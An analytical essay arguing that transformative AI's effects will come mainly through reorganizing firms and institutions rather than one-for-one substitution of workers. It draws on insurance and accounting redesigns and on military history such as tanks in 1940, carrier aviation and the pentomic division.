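# Why transformative AI may reorganize institutions rather than substitute for workers

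## The argument and its terms

Some writers argue that advanced AI will mainly change how firms, governments and armies are organized. They infer this from the history of war. Armed forces that gave a new weapon to their existing units often gained little from it, while the large gains went to those that changed their units, command and way of fighting. Economic forecasts often start by counting the tasks AI could take over from people, which on this view gives a poor idea of its effects.

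Suppose five people handle an insurance claim. A clerk records it, a second employee checks that the policy covers the loss, an assessor estimates the cost of the damage, a manager approves the payment and a cashier sends the money. The insurer could use a capable AI system in three ways.

An insurer whose claims pass through five employees in turn could have an AI system take over one step, checking policies. The employee who did that work would leave or move to other work, and claims would go through the same steps as before. The insurer could instead keep all five employees and give each an AI assistant. They would work faster, but each claim would still wait its turn at every desk. Or the insurer could rebuild the process so that one system reads the claim, checks the policy, estimates the damage and prepares the payment in a single pass, while one employee settles disputed cases. This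 would eliminate four of the five jobs and the hand-offs between them.

An American insurer had done much the same by 1990 with far weaker software. *Reengineering Work* (Hammer, 1990) describes Mutual Benefit Life, where an application for a policy could pass through 30 steps, five departments and 19 people. Most applications took 5 to 25 days, very little of which was spent working on them. Another insurer estimated that an application spent 22 days in process but was worked on for only 17 minutes. Mutual Benefit gave each application to a single "case manager", who used an expert system (a program that applies specialists' rules) and called in an underwriter or a doctor only for hard cases. Average turnaround fell to between two and five days. The company could handle more than twice as many new applications, and it cut 100 field office posts.

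Ford's accounts payable department, also in Hammer's article, shows how much the outcomes can differ. It employed more than 500 people in North America, and managers expected new computers and tidier procedures to cut that by about 20%. Then they looked at Mazda, which did the same work with five people. Ford stopped using invoices. A clerk at the loading dock now compared the goods with an order in a database, and the computer prepared the check. Headcount fell by 75% wherever Ford introduced the new process. The computer took over some of the clerks' matching of documents, but they had spent most of their time chasing documents that didn't match, and the new process eliminated that work. Hammer ran a consulting firm and chose successful examples, and he conceded that such a redesign is "an all-or-nothing proposition with an uncertain result", so the 75% shows what a good redesign can do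 but is weak evidence about the average one.

### What the terms mean

A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can complete, such as checking a policy or drafting a report. A job is a bundle of tasks. Forecasters switch between the two. The computer scientist Cal Newport noted in 2026 that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had repeatedly suggested that AI would automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, but was now saying that it would replace large parts of existing jobs. That changes the forecast from jobs to tasks. Neither forecast covers which jobs a firm would create if it started from scratch.

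Substitution means that a machine takes over a person's work while the surrounding organization stays the same. Economists use the term augmentation when a person keeps a task and does it with a machine's help, which also leaves the organization's structure unchanged. Reorganization is a change in which jobs, units, chains of command and procedures exist, whether or not the organization employs fewer people afterwards. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, build the same division into an economic model of the firm. In the short run, a firm takes the boundaries between jobs as given and chooses only where to use AI. In the long run, it also redraws those boundaries, and Demirer and colleagues expect this to produce the larger effects.

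Which of these terms fits can depend on whose position it describes. A writer for the Internet Governance Project argued in 2025 that military technology has augmented the soldier and seldom replaced him, giving the example of the cavalryman who exchanged a horse for an armored vehicle and took on a wider role. That is a fair description of the cavalryman, but the same change eliminated the army's cavalry units, which is reorganization.

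Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky proposed this definition in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 post for the funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. He defined the term by the AI's effect and left open how human-like the systems would be. Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. Economists sometimes mean something stricter. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses the term for machines that perform every economically valuable task better than humans, unaided, then gives Karnofsky's definition as though it were equivalent. Under the stricter definition, AI that people put to full use necessarily replaces all human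 labor, and no evidence about armies or firms could count against that claim. This report uses Karnofsky's definition because it leaves open how AI would produce its effect.

The last two terms are military. Force structure is the number, type and composition of an armed force's units. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Non-Force Structure* glossary entry defines it as the "numbers, size, and composition of the units" and gives divisions, ships and air wings as examples. Doctrine is an armed force's official teaching on how its units should fight together. The Canadian Forces describe it as authoritative, though commanders must use judgment in applying it. In an office, the organization chart is roughly equivalent to force structure, and procedures are roughly equivalent to doctrine.

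Force structure rarely changes all at once. Galvin and Bradford (2021), in *What is 'Force Structure'?*, a teaching paper from the US Army War College, explain that a service normally brings in a new weapon on a schedule and converts its units as production, training and buildings allow. At any moment the structure reflects dozens or hundreds of unfinished changes. A military reorganization, or a corporate one, seldom happens on a single day.

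### Structure and headcount

Whether an organization's structure changes is a separate question from whether it employs fewer people, though writers often assume that substitution means layoffs and reorganization means that everyone finds a new role. Reorganization can destroy jobs. At Ford, it eliminated nearly four times the share of jobs that managers had expected the conventional program to eliminate.

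All four combinations occur. Newport interviewed small-business owners who used AI heavily and found that they had it write quick, rough software tools for various parts of their operations. He had done similar work for a consulting firm in a summer job as a teenager, and it put none of the consultants out of work. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, gives a stylized case of job loss without redesign, in which a shop replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one employee to watch them. The French armies after the Revolution gained a new structure without a smaller workforce. In *Cavalry to Computer* (The National Interest, 1994), the defense analyst Andrew Krepinevich describes how the late eighteenth century brought in the division, a self-sufficient formation that could march on its own road, while mass conscription made field armies far larger. The headcount followed from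 politics and the structure partly from better roads and maps, which is a good reason to treat the two questions separately.

| | As many people, or more | Fewer people |
|---|---|---|
| **Structure stays** | Small firms have AI write rough software tools for odd jobs | Four checkout kiosks and one attendant replace four cashiers |
| **Structure changes** | French armies adopt the division while growing much larger | Mutual Benefit Life gives one case manager the work of up to 19 people and cuts 100 posts |

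The payments company Block is a current example for the bottom right. In February 2026 it laid off 4,000 people, about 40% of its staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, tied the cut to AI tools and "smaller and flatter teams" (Munis, 2026, *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete*). *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, by Dorsey and Botha, describes the intended structure. An AI system would maintain the up-to-date picture of the company's work that managers used to pass up and down the hierarchy, and only three roles would remain: specialists, people who own one problem for a set period, and coaches who also do the work themselves. By August, Dorsey was saying that Block developed and shipped products faster than before and that other businesses could copy the approach (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*),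 though he was judging his own decision a few months after making it.

Bank tellers have been through both kinds of change. Fortune (2026) recounts that total teller employment in the United States rose after cash machines took over a task at the center of the job, then fell steeply once customers could bank on their phones and had less reason to visit a branch. The essayist David Oks concludes that "paradigm replacement, not task automation" displaces workers, but that is too strong as a general rule. In Tawil's shop, the kiosks cut employment with no new paradigm, because demand for the product is more or less fixed and cheaper checkout does not bring in enough new business to re-employ the cashiers.

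### The argument in four premises

Sangeet Paul Choudary, in *The many fallacies of 'AI won't take your job'*, puts the case for reorganization in explicitly military terms, with the German campaign of 1940 as the model. Other writers make only parts of it. Laid out in order, with what would refute each premise, it runs:

1. New military technology has paid off mainly through changed organization. This is false if armed forces that put new weapons into unchanged units gained about as much as those that built new units and doctrine.
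2. AI resembles those technologies in the relevant ways. This is false if AI can itself do the operating, coordinating and adapting that earlier technologies left to people.
3. AI's main effects will therefore come through reorganization. This is false if AI systems fill existing posts one by one, and most of the effect arrives while organization charts and procedures stay as they were.
4. Forecasts that add up substituted tasks therefore mislead about size, timing and risk. This is false if such forecasts, made in advance, prove roughly right about how much output and employment change, when they change, and where the dangers arise.

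The military premise rests heavily on Krepinevich, who counted as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century. In his account, all the major armed forces usually acquired the new technology fairly quickly, and those that fell behind did so because they failed to create new concepts and organizations. In 1940, for instance, British and French armored forces were about equal to Germany's in size and quality. But the evidence is somewhat circular. Krepinevich defines a military revolution as new technology and new systems combined with new operating concepts and organizational adaptation, so he would not have counted a weapon that transformed war without organizational change. The premise needs testing on cases that were not selected by that definition. It also holds only that large gains require reorganization, not that reorganization will bring gains. War on the Rocks (2025)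 cites the "Pentomic" US Army of the 1950s as a force that redesigned itself around a technological promise and found its assumptions wrong or overstated. That example is a warning to reformers, but it is compatible with the premise.

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021), the best-developed account of how AI resembles earlier technology, partly undercuts the usual examples. It classes AI with electricity rather than with narrow advances like the aircraft carrier. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, spreads into most uses and brings benefits through changes in the things around it, and Ding and Dafoe think AI is plausibly one too. Factories that merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained very little energy efficiency. The main benefits came after they rebuilt the plant so that each machine had its own motor. Electricity therefore supports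 the same conclusion as the weapons examples, but with a longer timetable. Ding and Dafoe found that electrical innovations took many decades to spread across military branches, while Krepinevich gives ten to twenty years for recent military transitions.

Unlike a motor or a tank, however, AI might be able to hold a job in an organization. Tawil reports that some researchers expect "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that could replace a remote employee without any other changes. If they are right, the analogy fails where the argument most depends on it, because the technology would adapt to the organization, which could then benefit without rebuilding anything.

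Choudary would answer that the job itself may not last. He describes jobs as "artifacts of organizational design", which exist because a system needs someone to handle particular decisions and dependencies. Once word processors made documents easy to edit, everyone did their own typing, and few offices had a reason to employ a typist of any kind. Typists had expected instead to lose out to colleagues who had mastered the word processor. Even a perfect drop-in replacement for a typist would have filled a job that was disappearing. This shows that substitution can be a passing stage, but not that the stage is short or that its effects are small while it lasts, and the premise about AI's main effects depends on at least one of those.

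The last premise, about forecasts, needs separate support. Even if reorganization dominates, a count of tasks could still be a useful guide to its size if the firms with the most replaceable tasks also reorganized most. Demirer and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. Among workflows with the same share of steps that AI could do, AI carried out fewer of those steps when they were scattered along the sequence than when they were side by side. A count of tasks also covers only the work AI could reach. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) notes that exposure scores, which estimate the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, leave open what happens to the remaining work. Tawil treats task-based estimates as an upper bound on what AI could automate. That is reasonable for automation, but the bound doesn't hold for job losses when a redesign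 removes work that no machine has taken over, as happened when Ford stopped asking its suppliers for invoices.

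## How tanks, aircraft carriers and light machine guns changed armed forces

In his article for The National Interest, Krepinevich defines a military revolution by four elements and holds that each is necessary but none is sufficient. For tanks, the elements were a new technology (the internal combustion engine), a system that used it (the tank itself), a new idea of how to fight with tanks, and units that could carry out that idea.

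Krepinevich applies this rule strictly. American forces won a quick, one-sided victory in the 1991 Gulf War, but they dropped about nine thousand laser-guided bombs, roughly as many as over Southeast Asia in 1972, and fought with no major new type of unit. He therefore classed the war as only an early sign of a revolution. This strict definition makes his evidence circular.

Hundley's *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations* (1999), a study from the research institute RAND, partly avoids this problem. It defines a revolution as a shift in how forces operate that makes a leading power's core skill obsolete or creates a new core skill. This definition partly includes changed doctrine, but it does not require new units or other changes in organization. Hundley still found that every successful revolution driven by technology appeared to combine technology, doctrine and organization. He also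 thought that there had probably been as many failed revolutions as successful ones, and that some failed because the new force structure required too large a change in existing organizations.

The writers on this subject are less independent of one another than they seem. Andrew Marshall ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studied long-term military competition. In his foreword to Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002), he recalls asking Krepinevich to assess whether Soviet theorists were right to expect a major change in warfare, and says the assessment drew its analogies from the 1920s and 1930s. The office also commissioned the main comparison of American and British carriers, by Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, who describe its origins in *Innovation in Carrier Aviation* (2011). Van Tol, who had worked in the office, based his account in *Military Innovation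 and Carrier Aviation* (1997) on that comparison. Their facts may be sound, but people who wanted lessons for reorganizing the American military chose which cases to study.

The best evidence would come from forces that had similar weapons and different organizations, or from one force before and after a change.

### Tanks in 1940

Armies first used tanks to do an existing job better. Tanks helped infantry attack trenches by crushing barbed wire and silencing, at close range, the machine guns that artillery had missed. At Cambrai in November 1917, nearly 500 British tanks led an attack that broke the German lines on a 12-kilometer front within hours. According to Krepinevich, British commanders had made no plans to exploit such a fast breakthrough. Better organization alone would not have fixed everything, because tanks also broke down and wireless sets were unreliable.

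One-for-one replacement would have meant keeping the tank as a mobile gun for the infantry. France came close to this. General Estienne, who had conceived the idea of an armored vehicle during the war, called for a primitive armored division in 1922. The high command ignored him, abolished the separate tank headquarters and put tanks under the infantry. The most common French tank of 1940, the Renault R35, was built to support infantry. It had a crew of two, so the man who was not driving had to command the tank, load the gun and fire it. French tanks generally had thicker armor than German ones, which Tanks Encyclopedia, in *Light, medium, heavy tanks and armored cars*, attributes to the plan to spread them among infantry units.

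The choice was as much political as military. Doughty's 1974 article *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army* shows that many French politicians believed in the "nation in arms", a mass of citizen-soldiers who would defend the country but could not easily attack another one or overthrow the republic. Large tank units needed long-serving specialists and looked aggressive. In 1934 Charles de Gaulle, then a lieutenant colonel, confirmed his opponents' fears by proposing six armored divisions manned by 100,000 professional soldiers and suggesting that France might sometimes want to strike first. Léon Blum, the Socialist leader, called the idea a "menace to peace", and the dispute over professional soldiers displaced discussion of what massed tanks could do. France built thousands of tanks, but the organization that suited them clashed with its idea of a republican army.

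Germany's panzer divisions each had roughly 150 to 340 tanks and several battalions of motorized infantry, plus artillery, engineers, reconnaissance troops and signallers, all able to move at roughly the tanks' pace. Infantry remained essential to these divisions, despite predictions that tanks would make infantry obsolete. France had also formed a few armored divisions by 1940. According to an unsigned article on the military history site Weapons and Warfare, one of them had about 60 heavy Char B1 bis tanks and 78 lighter Hotchkiss tanks, but only one battalion of mechanized infantry. The Char B1 was originally an infantry-support tank, with a top speed of 18 miles per hour.

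Tank numbers do not explain Germany's defeat of France in 1940. Doughty counts about 2,430 French tanks and 2,439 German ones on the western front that May, excluding command vehicles. *The Chieftain's Hatch*, a history column from the company behind the game World of Tanks, puts the French total above 3,200 and says that Britain and Belgium added a few more. Germany had no meaningful numerical advantage on either count, and more than half of its tanks were light models with thin armor. It put its tanks into ten divisions and massed most of those in an armored group and two corps, while France spread three armored divisions, three mechanized divisions and 27 separate tank battalions among eight armies.

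The German and French armies also differed in command. Nearly every German tank had at least a radio receiver, so an officer could redirect a whole company on the move. Many French tanks, including most R35s, had no radio. *A Policy of Defeat*, in Small Wars Journal, describes how the commission that wrote the French army's manual accepted that new equipment would speed up battle but did not think this required a new approach to command. German doctrine told a commander what to achieve and left him to choose the method. But part of the German advantage was probably equipment rather than organization, since a French army with German radios and unchanged units would presumably have fought better than it did.

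Krepinevich attributes the six-week German victory primarily to new concepts and a flexible organization. Other historians give more weight to the plan, to chance and to mistakes by both high commands. The German plan sent most of the panzer divisions through the wooded Ardennes while the best Allied forces moved north into Belgium, away from the main attack. Another Weapons and Warfare article argues that Germany won partly because its own high command lost control of the battle for a time. On 14 May, the day after German troops crossed the Meuse, General Guderian decided to drive west immediately, and the rest of the army had to follow. The historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, whom the article quotes, called the campaign "an improvised but successful Blitzkrieg" and the invasion of Russia "a planned but unsuccessful one".

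This weakens the idea that Germany had designed a complete new system of war and then carried it out, but it weakens the claim about organization less. Guderian could improvise because he had a corps of panzer divisions that could keep moving without waiting for the rest of the army. A French commander whose tank battalions were spread among the infantry could not have made the same decision, however bold he was. The panzer division gave Germany an option that France lacked, and the plan, French errors and some luck made it decisive in 1940. How much each factor contributed to the victory remains uncertain. Germany's defeat in Russia, with the same kind of division, fits Krepinevich's view that good organization is not sufficient.

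### Aircraft carriers

Navies first wanted aircraft to observe for their battleships. Battleship guns could fire farther than their crews could see, and an observer in the air could report where the shells fell. Aircraft could also take over the job of looking for the enemy fleet from surface ships. Replacing those spotters and scouts one for one would have taken only a few aircraft, and the battle line could have stayed as it was. According to van Tol, the Royal Navy held to a clear idea of this kind, in which aircraft would help bring about a battle that guns would win.

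The American navy started in much the same way. Its first carrier, USS Langley, was a converted coal ship that entered service in 1922, and its airmen copied British procedures. *Midway* (Wildenberg 2005) explains why these procedures kept the number of aircraft low. Each plane needed a clear deck, so the crew had to stop it, move it onto the elevator and lower it before the next one could land. When Captain Joseph Reeves took command of the fleet's aircraft squadrons in October 1925, he found that Langley had never had more than six planes in the air at once.

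Reeves, a gunnery expert, came from the Naval War College, where war games on paper had persuaded him that a carrier's striking power depended mainly on how many aircraft it could have aloft. On Langley he treated getting more planes into the air as a problem of drill. Naval Gazing's *Carrier Operations Part 3* (2025), an article on a naval history blog, describes the changes. Wires across the deck caught a hook on the landing plane and stopped it in a known place. Specialized crews in colored shirts then divided the work, with one man freeing the hook, others pushing the plane forward, and others refueling or checking it. A wire-rope barrier protected the planes parked at the front of the deck from any aircraft that missed the wires. Planes no longer had to go below after each landing, and the time for each landing fell from three and a half minutes to 90 seconds or less.

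By February 1926 Langley could keep 16 planes in the air at once, and a year later 22. It had 42 aboard when it left San Diego in April 1928, but that figure counts planes carried rather than flying, and it came after a refit that enlarged the flight deck. The fairest comparison is therefore the rise from 6 to 22 in about 14 months. This is unusually good evidence for the premise because the ship and most of its equipment stayed the same while the work around the aircraft changed. The barrier and the wires were new, but they were simple and would have done little for a crew that still sent each plane below.

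Other navies had similar machines and did less with them. The British were ahead in 1918, but that year the new Royal Air Force (RAF) absorbed the navy's aviation units, and officers who wanted to fly had to join a service that rewarded belief in strategic bombing. Van Tol reports that the RAF consistently opposed larger carrier capacity, because the navy's aircraft came out of the same budget as the RAF's own bombers. Naval Gazing adds that the RAF thought untrained ground personnel could work a flight deck. The US Navy created a Bureau of Aeronautics in 1921, which bought the aircraft and trained the pilots, and from 1925 the law required aviators to command carriers. Since hardly any pilots were senior enough, the navy ran a short course to qualify older officers, which Reeves took. An ambitious American officer could therefore go into aviation and still hope to command a ship. Britain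 had also built its four carriers before anyone understood sustained flight operations, and it could not afford to replace them.

Japan is a harder case because it also reorganized, and in one respect did so earlier. In April 1941 it combined its three carrier divisions into the First Air Fleet, which could launch much larger strikes than a single ship. That fleet attacked Pearl Harbor in December, but the attack also relied on a small technical fix. Wirtz (2023) recounts in *A Strategist's Guide to Disruptive Innovation* that the Japanese added wooden fins that let their torpedoes run in the harbor's shallow water, which the American navy had not anticipated. A modest change to a weapon can sometimes have a very large effect without any new unit.

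Japan left other practices unchanged. Its crews stored and prepared aircraft in the hangar instead of parking them on deck, so the size of the hangar limited the number aboard. A typical Japanese carrier had 63 aircraft, compared with 72 on an American one. American exercises in the early 1930s had shown that the carrier that struck first usually won, so the US Navy gave each carrier a squadron of scout bombers, which could find and bomb enemy ships. Japan put no scouting squadrons on its carriers and relied on a few floatplanes from cruisers.

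These differences mattered at Midway in June 1942. Wildenberg argues that the American deck park let three carriers bring almost as many aircraft as Japan's four, or 216 planes against 252 on the standard complements. The extra dive-bombing squadron from the carrier Enterprise helped the Americans hit three Japanese carriers within minutes, while crews were fueling and arming planes in the hangars. But the deck park also meant that a carrier had to launch its whole strike together, and planes with different speeds and ranges then lost touch with one another. The torpedo squadrons arrived without fighter cover and Japanese defenders nearly wiped them out, while the dive-bombers from a third carrier, Hornet, never found the enemy. Two groups of dive-bombers reached the target at the same time by luck. Japan's method, in which each carrier contributed one attack squadron and some fighters to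 a joint strike, was better suited to coordinated attacks.

At the time of Midway, which histories tend to present as the moment when the carrier replaced the battleship, the American navy had not yet worked out how to make that change. *Replacing Battleships with Aircraft Carriers in the Pacific in World War II* (Hone, 2013) calls it a myth that doctrine at the time of Pearl Harbor allowed a "straightforward substitution" of carriers for the damaged battleships. The navy had seen in exercises what carriers could do by themselves. In January 1929, 83 planes from USS Saratoga carried out a mock raid on the Panama Canal, and in 1932 planes from Lexington did the same at Pearl Harbor. According to *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* (Jones, 2026), official evaluations of both exercises dwelt on operational shortcomings. As late as 1939, Admiral Ernest King warned against using carriers for sustained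 strikes. The navy had practical reasons for caution, since the bombs of the 1920s could not sink a battleship and it had too few carriers to practice with several at a time.

After Pearl Harbor put the battleships out of action, carriers became the main striking force, and the navy suffered for its incomplete preparation. In the fighting around Guadalcanal in late 1942, carriers operated singly or in loose pairs, without standard formations, and could not reliably direct their fighters. Two of them, Wasp and the original Hornet, were lost within weeks. Jones finds that individual admirals drove the reforms at first, through memos and critiques, and that the navy had no system for learning from combat until 1943.

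The result, by early 1944, was Task Force 58. Several carriers sailed in each group and shared their fighter defense. Each ship had a combat information center, where staff combined radar and radio reports into one picture of the surrounding airspace. A common doctrine, issued in mid-1943, let commanders move carriers between groups without retraining. Attacks began with fighters at dawn, followed by repeated waves of bombers, whereas earlier raids had struck only once. Part of this system came from Britain. According to Hone and colleagues, the Royal Navy had shown American observers how to guide fighters by radar, and an American admiral tested the method in the summer of 1941.

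Industrial strength is another explanation for the American victory over Japan. The United States had five first-line carriers in 1939, and by the end of the war it had added 17 large carriers, eight light ones and 77 escort carriers. Japan could not have matched that with any doctrine, and better organization might have delayed its defeat but not prevented it. But the building program itself followed a decision about force structure. Wirtz notes that the navy cancelled its planned Montana-class battleships after Midway. Langley's record and the comparison of aircraft per carrier are better evidence for the importance of organization than the outcome of the Pacific war, because neither depends on how many ships each side could build.

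### Light machine guns

A British infantry battalion went to France in 1914 with about 1,000 men and two heavy machine guns. Each water-cooled gun sat on a tripod and needed a team of men to move it, so it could support an attack from behind but had trouble keeping up with one. One man could carry and fire a light machine gun. Replacing the heavy guns with light ones would have made the same job easier, while the riflemen went on attacking in lines.

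In October 1915 the British Army began gathering its heavy Vickers guns into a separate Machine Gun Corps, and battalions received a small number of light Lewis guns in their place. The larger change came in February 1917, when the army issued a training pamphlet, SS 143, that reorganized the platoon, a unit of up to about 50 men under a junior officer. Until then most of the platoon had carried the same weapon. SS 143 divided it into four sections, one with a Lewis gun, one of riflemen, one that threw hand grenades and one that fired grenades from rifles.

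Before the reorganization, a platoon that met a machine-gun post the artillery had missed had to rush it or wait for help from another unit. In the new platoon, the Lewis gun and the rifle grenades kept the defenders under fire while the other sections moved around the side and attacked. Decisions that had belonged to a company or battalion commander moved down to a lieutenant, and often to the corporal in charge of a section. By 1918 most platoons had two Lewis guns. A battalion had more than 30, up from two machine guns in 1914, though it had fewer men.

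Light machine guns partly substituted for soldiers, since Britain was short of men by 1918 and the guns made up for some of the shortage. But a battalion that had only swapped riflemen for gunners could not have sent one part of a platoon forward while another part gave covering fire, which is the main reason to think the reorganization mattered.

The German army made a similar change. Krepinevich describes how, late in the war, it replaced long bombardments and massed frontal assaults with short bombardments and infiltration, in which small groups slipped past strongpoints. The light machine gun became the dominant weapon of its assault troops. Using these methods, the Germans advanced up to about 40 miles in the spring of 1918, after more than three years in which attacks on the Western Front had usually gained only a few. The offensives then ran short of supplies and reserves, and Germany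 lost many of its best soldiers in them.

It is hard to say how much of the gain came from reorganizing the platoon. Artillery became far more accurate in the same years, a unit with more machine guns has more firepower however it is organized, and German divisions had just arrived from the east after Russia left the war. No army kept old-style platoons with the new guns long enough for a fair comparison. Both sides had also adopted similar methods by 1918, so neither gained a lasting advantage. Krepinevich thinks this is typical and that rivals since Napoleon's time have copied or countered new ways of fighting fairly quickly. Of the three cases, this one shows most clearly how a weapon can change the smallest unit that uses it, but it has the weakest evidence of how much the change helped.

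## Wrong forecasts, direct replacements and failed reorganizations in military history

Advocates of reorganization usually cite tanks, carriers and light machine guns. Other cases could count against their argument, such as a new weapon replacing an older branch of the armed forces outright, or bringing large gains to units that stayed as they were. Both have happened, though outright replacement has been much rarer than people predicted.

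### Forecasts of outright replacement

J. F. C. Fuller, a British officer who planned tank operations in the First World War, and the military writer Basil Liddell Hart argued throughout the 1920s for armies built around tanks. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025), a US Army War College commentary, says both believed that the tank would make infantry largely obsolete. That describes Fuller better than Liddell Hart, who wanted some infantry to ride in armored vehicles alongside the tanks.

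Early trials encouraged the reformers. Hundley recounts that an armored force drove 25 miles and wrecked the defenders' position in exercises on Salisbury Plain in the late 1920s. The army's leaders still rejected a force of all-tank units, which would have upset too many traditional regiments. Hundley suspects that the reformers' stridency hardened the opposition.

Britain nevertheless tried something like Fuller's idea in battle. The armored brigades that fought in the North African desert in 1941 and 1942 were almost all tanks and expected little help from infantry or artillery. German commanders repeatedly drew them onto hidden antitank guns. In 1942 the British army replaced one of the two tank brigades in each armored division with infantry. The American army made a similar correction. Its first armored divisions, formed in 1940, had eight battalions of tanks and two of infantry, but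 by the end of 1943 most had three of each. The tank changed how infantry traveled and fought, but armies that used tanks well still needed a lot of infantry beside them.

In *The Command of the Air* (1921), the Italian general Giulio Douhet made a bolder forecast, that bombers would force a country to surrender by destroying its cities while armies only held the line. In the Second World War, Allied aircraft dropped about 2.7 million tons of bombs on Germany and occupied Europe, but the German army fought on until Allied and Soviet troops had overrun most of the country. Japan fits the forecast better, since it surrendered before anyone invaded its home islands, but a naval blockade had also cut off its imports and the Soviet Union had just attacked its army in Manchuria. Hundley thinks the aircraft and bombs of the time were inadequate for strategic bombing, and that nuclear weapons and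 intercontinental bombers and missiles later made it a revolution in warfare.

The United States learned in the Korean War that nuclear weapons could not replace an army. *The Pentomic Transition*, an army monograph (Byler 2020), reports that the US Army shrank from 8,267,000 soldiers to 554,000 in the three years after the Second World War, while the Department of Defense expected its atomic monopoly to offset Soviet and Chinese numbers. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the government chose not to use the bomb and needed infantry at once. The understrength divisions it sent from Japan lost their first battles.

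Britain's defense white paper of April 1957, the work of the minister Duncan Sandys, predicted that guided missiles would eventually replace the fighters that defended the country. It concluded that the RAF was unlikely to need a fighter more advanced than the future Lightning, then in development, and the government stopped work on later types. The RAF has since bought the Phantom, the Tornado and the Typhoon. Britain did deploy antiaircraft missiles, but a missile cannot fly alongside an unidentified aircraft, look at it and turn back, which was most of what British interceptors did for the rest of the Cold War. Sandys was closer to the truth about bombers. His review also cancelled a planned supersonic bomber in favor of ballistic missiles, and in 1969 submarine-launched missiles replaced the RAF's bombers in the main nuclear role, which moved the job from the air force to the navy.

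Fuller, Douhet and Sandys each identified a machine that could do the most prominent job of an older arm but gave too little weight to the arm's other jobs. Infantry also held ground, armies occupied territory, and fighter pilots identified unknown aircraft. All three men also underestimated the enemy's response. But these forecasts are famous because they were wrong. Correct forecasts are rarely cited, and anyone who predicted in 1920 that engines would replace cavalry horses was right.

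### Weapons that fitted existing units

In 1866 Prussian infantry defeated an Austrian army whose soldiers still rammed each bullet down the muzzle of the rifle. The Prussians loaded at the breech, the rear end of the barrel, which let them fire several times as fast, even while lying down. Britain and the United States then made a direct substitution by cutting open the barrels of muzzle-loaders they already owned and fitting a hinged breech. The battalions that received these rifles kept their companies, their officers and, at first, their formations.

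Tactics changed later, once both sides had breech-loaders. At Saint-Privat in August 1870, the Prussian Guard attacked up an open slope in close formation and lost about 8,000 men to French rifle fire. Armies argued for decades afterward about how far to spread out their men. The French rifle had about twice the range of the Prussian one, but France lost the war, partly because Prussia had better artillery and mobilized faster. Breech-loaders gave an army a quick advantage over an enemy without them, and armies changed their tactics mostly to survive once the enemy had them too.

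Jets displaced propeller fighters with even less disturbance. American fighter wings that changed to jets kept their squadrons, and their pilots still flew in groups of four. Air bases needed longer runways, and jets burned fuel so quickly that commanders in Korea sent them to the front in small groups a few minutes apart to keep some always on patrol. The gain in performance was large. The Soviet-built MiG-15, which appeared over Korea in November 1950, outclassed every American fighter there, and within a year the United States had moved its B-29 bombers to night raids. The US Air Force sent a better jet, the F-86 Sabre, to counter the MiG-15. Reorganizing the older squadrons would not have solved the problem.

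Hundley's study describes another case that fits the premise poorly, although he uses it to make a different point. British colonial forces added a few machine guns to otherwise ordinary columns and won very one-sided victories. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, by his figures, about 11,000 of the enemy died, against 48 soldiers on the British side. He also compares the British victory over the Zulus at Ulundi in 1879, where the British had four Gatling guns, with the destruction of a British force without them at Isandlwana earlier that year. That comparison is weaker than it looks because the force at Ulundi was much larger, though Hundley calls the two similar in size, and it fought in a closed square, while the troops at Isandlwana were strung out around an unfortified camp.

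These cases show that a new weapon can bring large gains to unchanged units if it does the same job as its predecessor, with the same crew in the same place, or if the enemy has no answer to it. Jet squadrons did not need a new design because air forces had spent thirty years building squadrons, ground crews and control systems around fighters. The machine gun's advantage in colonial wars was less durable, and the old infantry formations failed in 1914 against an enemy who also had machine guns.

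### The army horse

The British army had nearly 900,000 horses and mules in 1917. Most of them pulled guns and wagons. They ate so much that Britain shipped slightly more fodder than ammunition, by weight, to France during the war. Trucks at first replaced wagons in supply columns that otherwise worked as before. By 1939 the British army had almost no horses. The German army still relied on them, with several thousand in a typical infantry division. It took more than 600,000 into the Soviet Union in 1941.

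Replacing horses with engines led armies to reorganize. Engines required fuel depots, mechanics and spare parts, while armies no longer needed farriers, veterinary hospitals and fodder trains. Armies could build panzer divisions only once infantry, guns and supplies could all keep up with tanks, which horse-drawn units could not do.

Engines replaced horses almost completely, and the new units had no other work for them. Armies still used pack animals for a few tasks, such as carrying supplies up Italian mountains where trucks could not go, and the US Army kept pack mules until 1956, but these tasks needed only a tiny fraction of the former number. Cavalrymen fared better because they could learn to drive a scout car, fire its gun and report what they saw. Horses contributed only their power to pull and carry, which engines supplied more cheaply almost everywhere.

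Reorganization explains why mechanized armies became so much more effective. Whether those who had served in the old organization found a place in the new one depended on what else each could do and whether the engine could do it too.

### The pentomic division

In the 1950s the US Army reorganized its infantry divisions around nuclear weapons and came to regret it. *The Rise and Fall of the Pentomic Army* (Williams, 2022) describes the problem the Army was trying to solve. Since 1939 an American infantry division had contained three regiments of three battalions each, so that a commander could send two regiments forward and hold one in reserve. On an atomic battlefield, one bomb could destroy the reserve. The pentomic division (from "penta" and "atomic") replaced the regiments with five battle groups of five companies each. The groups were meant to spread out, let an attacker push in between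 them and then destroy him with the division's own nuclear weapons.

Budgets influenced the Army's reorganization as much as tactics did. President Eisenhower relied on bombers and missiles to deter war, and by 1957, Byler notes, the Army received only 22 percent of defense spending, less than half the Air Force's share. A division designed for atomic war helped the Army claim a role. General Maxwell Taylor, the Army's chief of staff, announced the new design in October 1956, and it lasted a little over six years.

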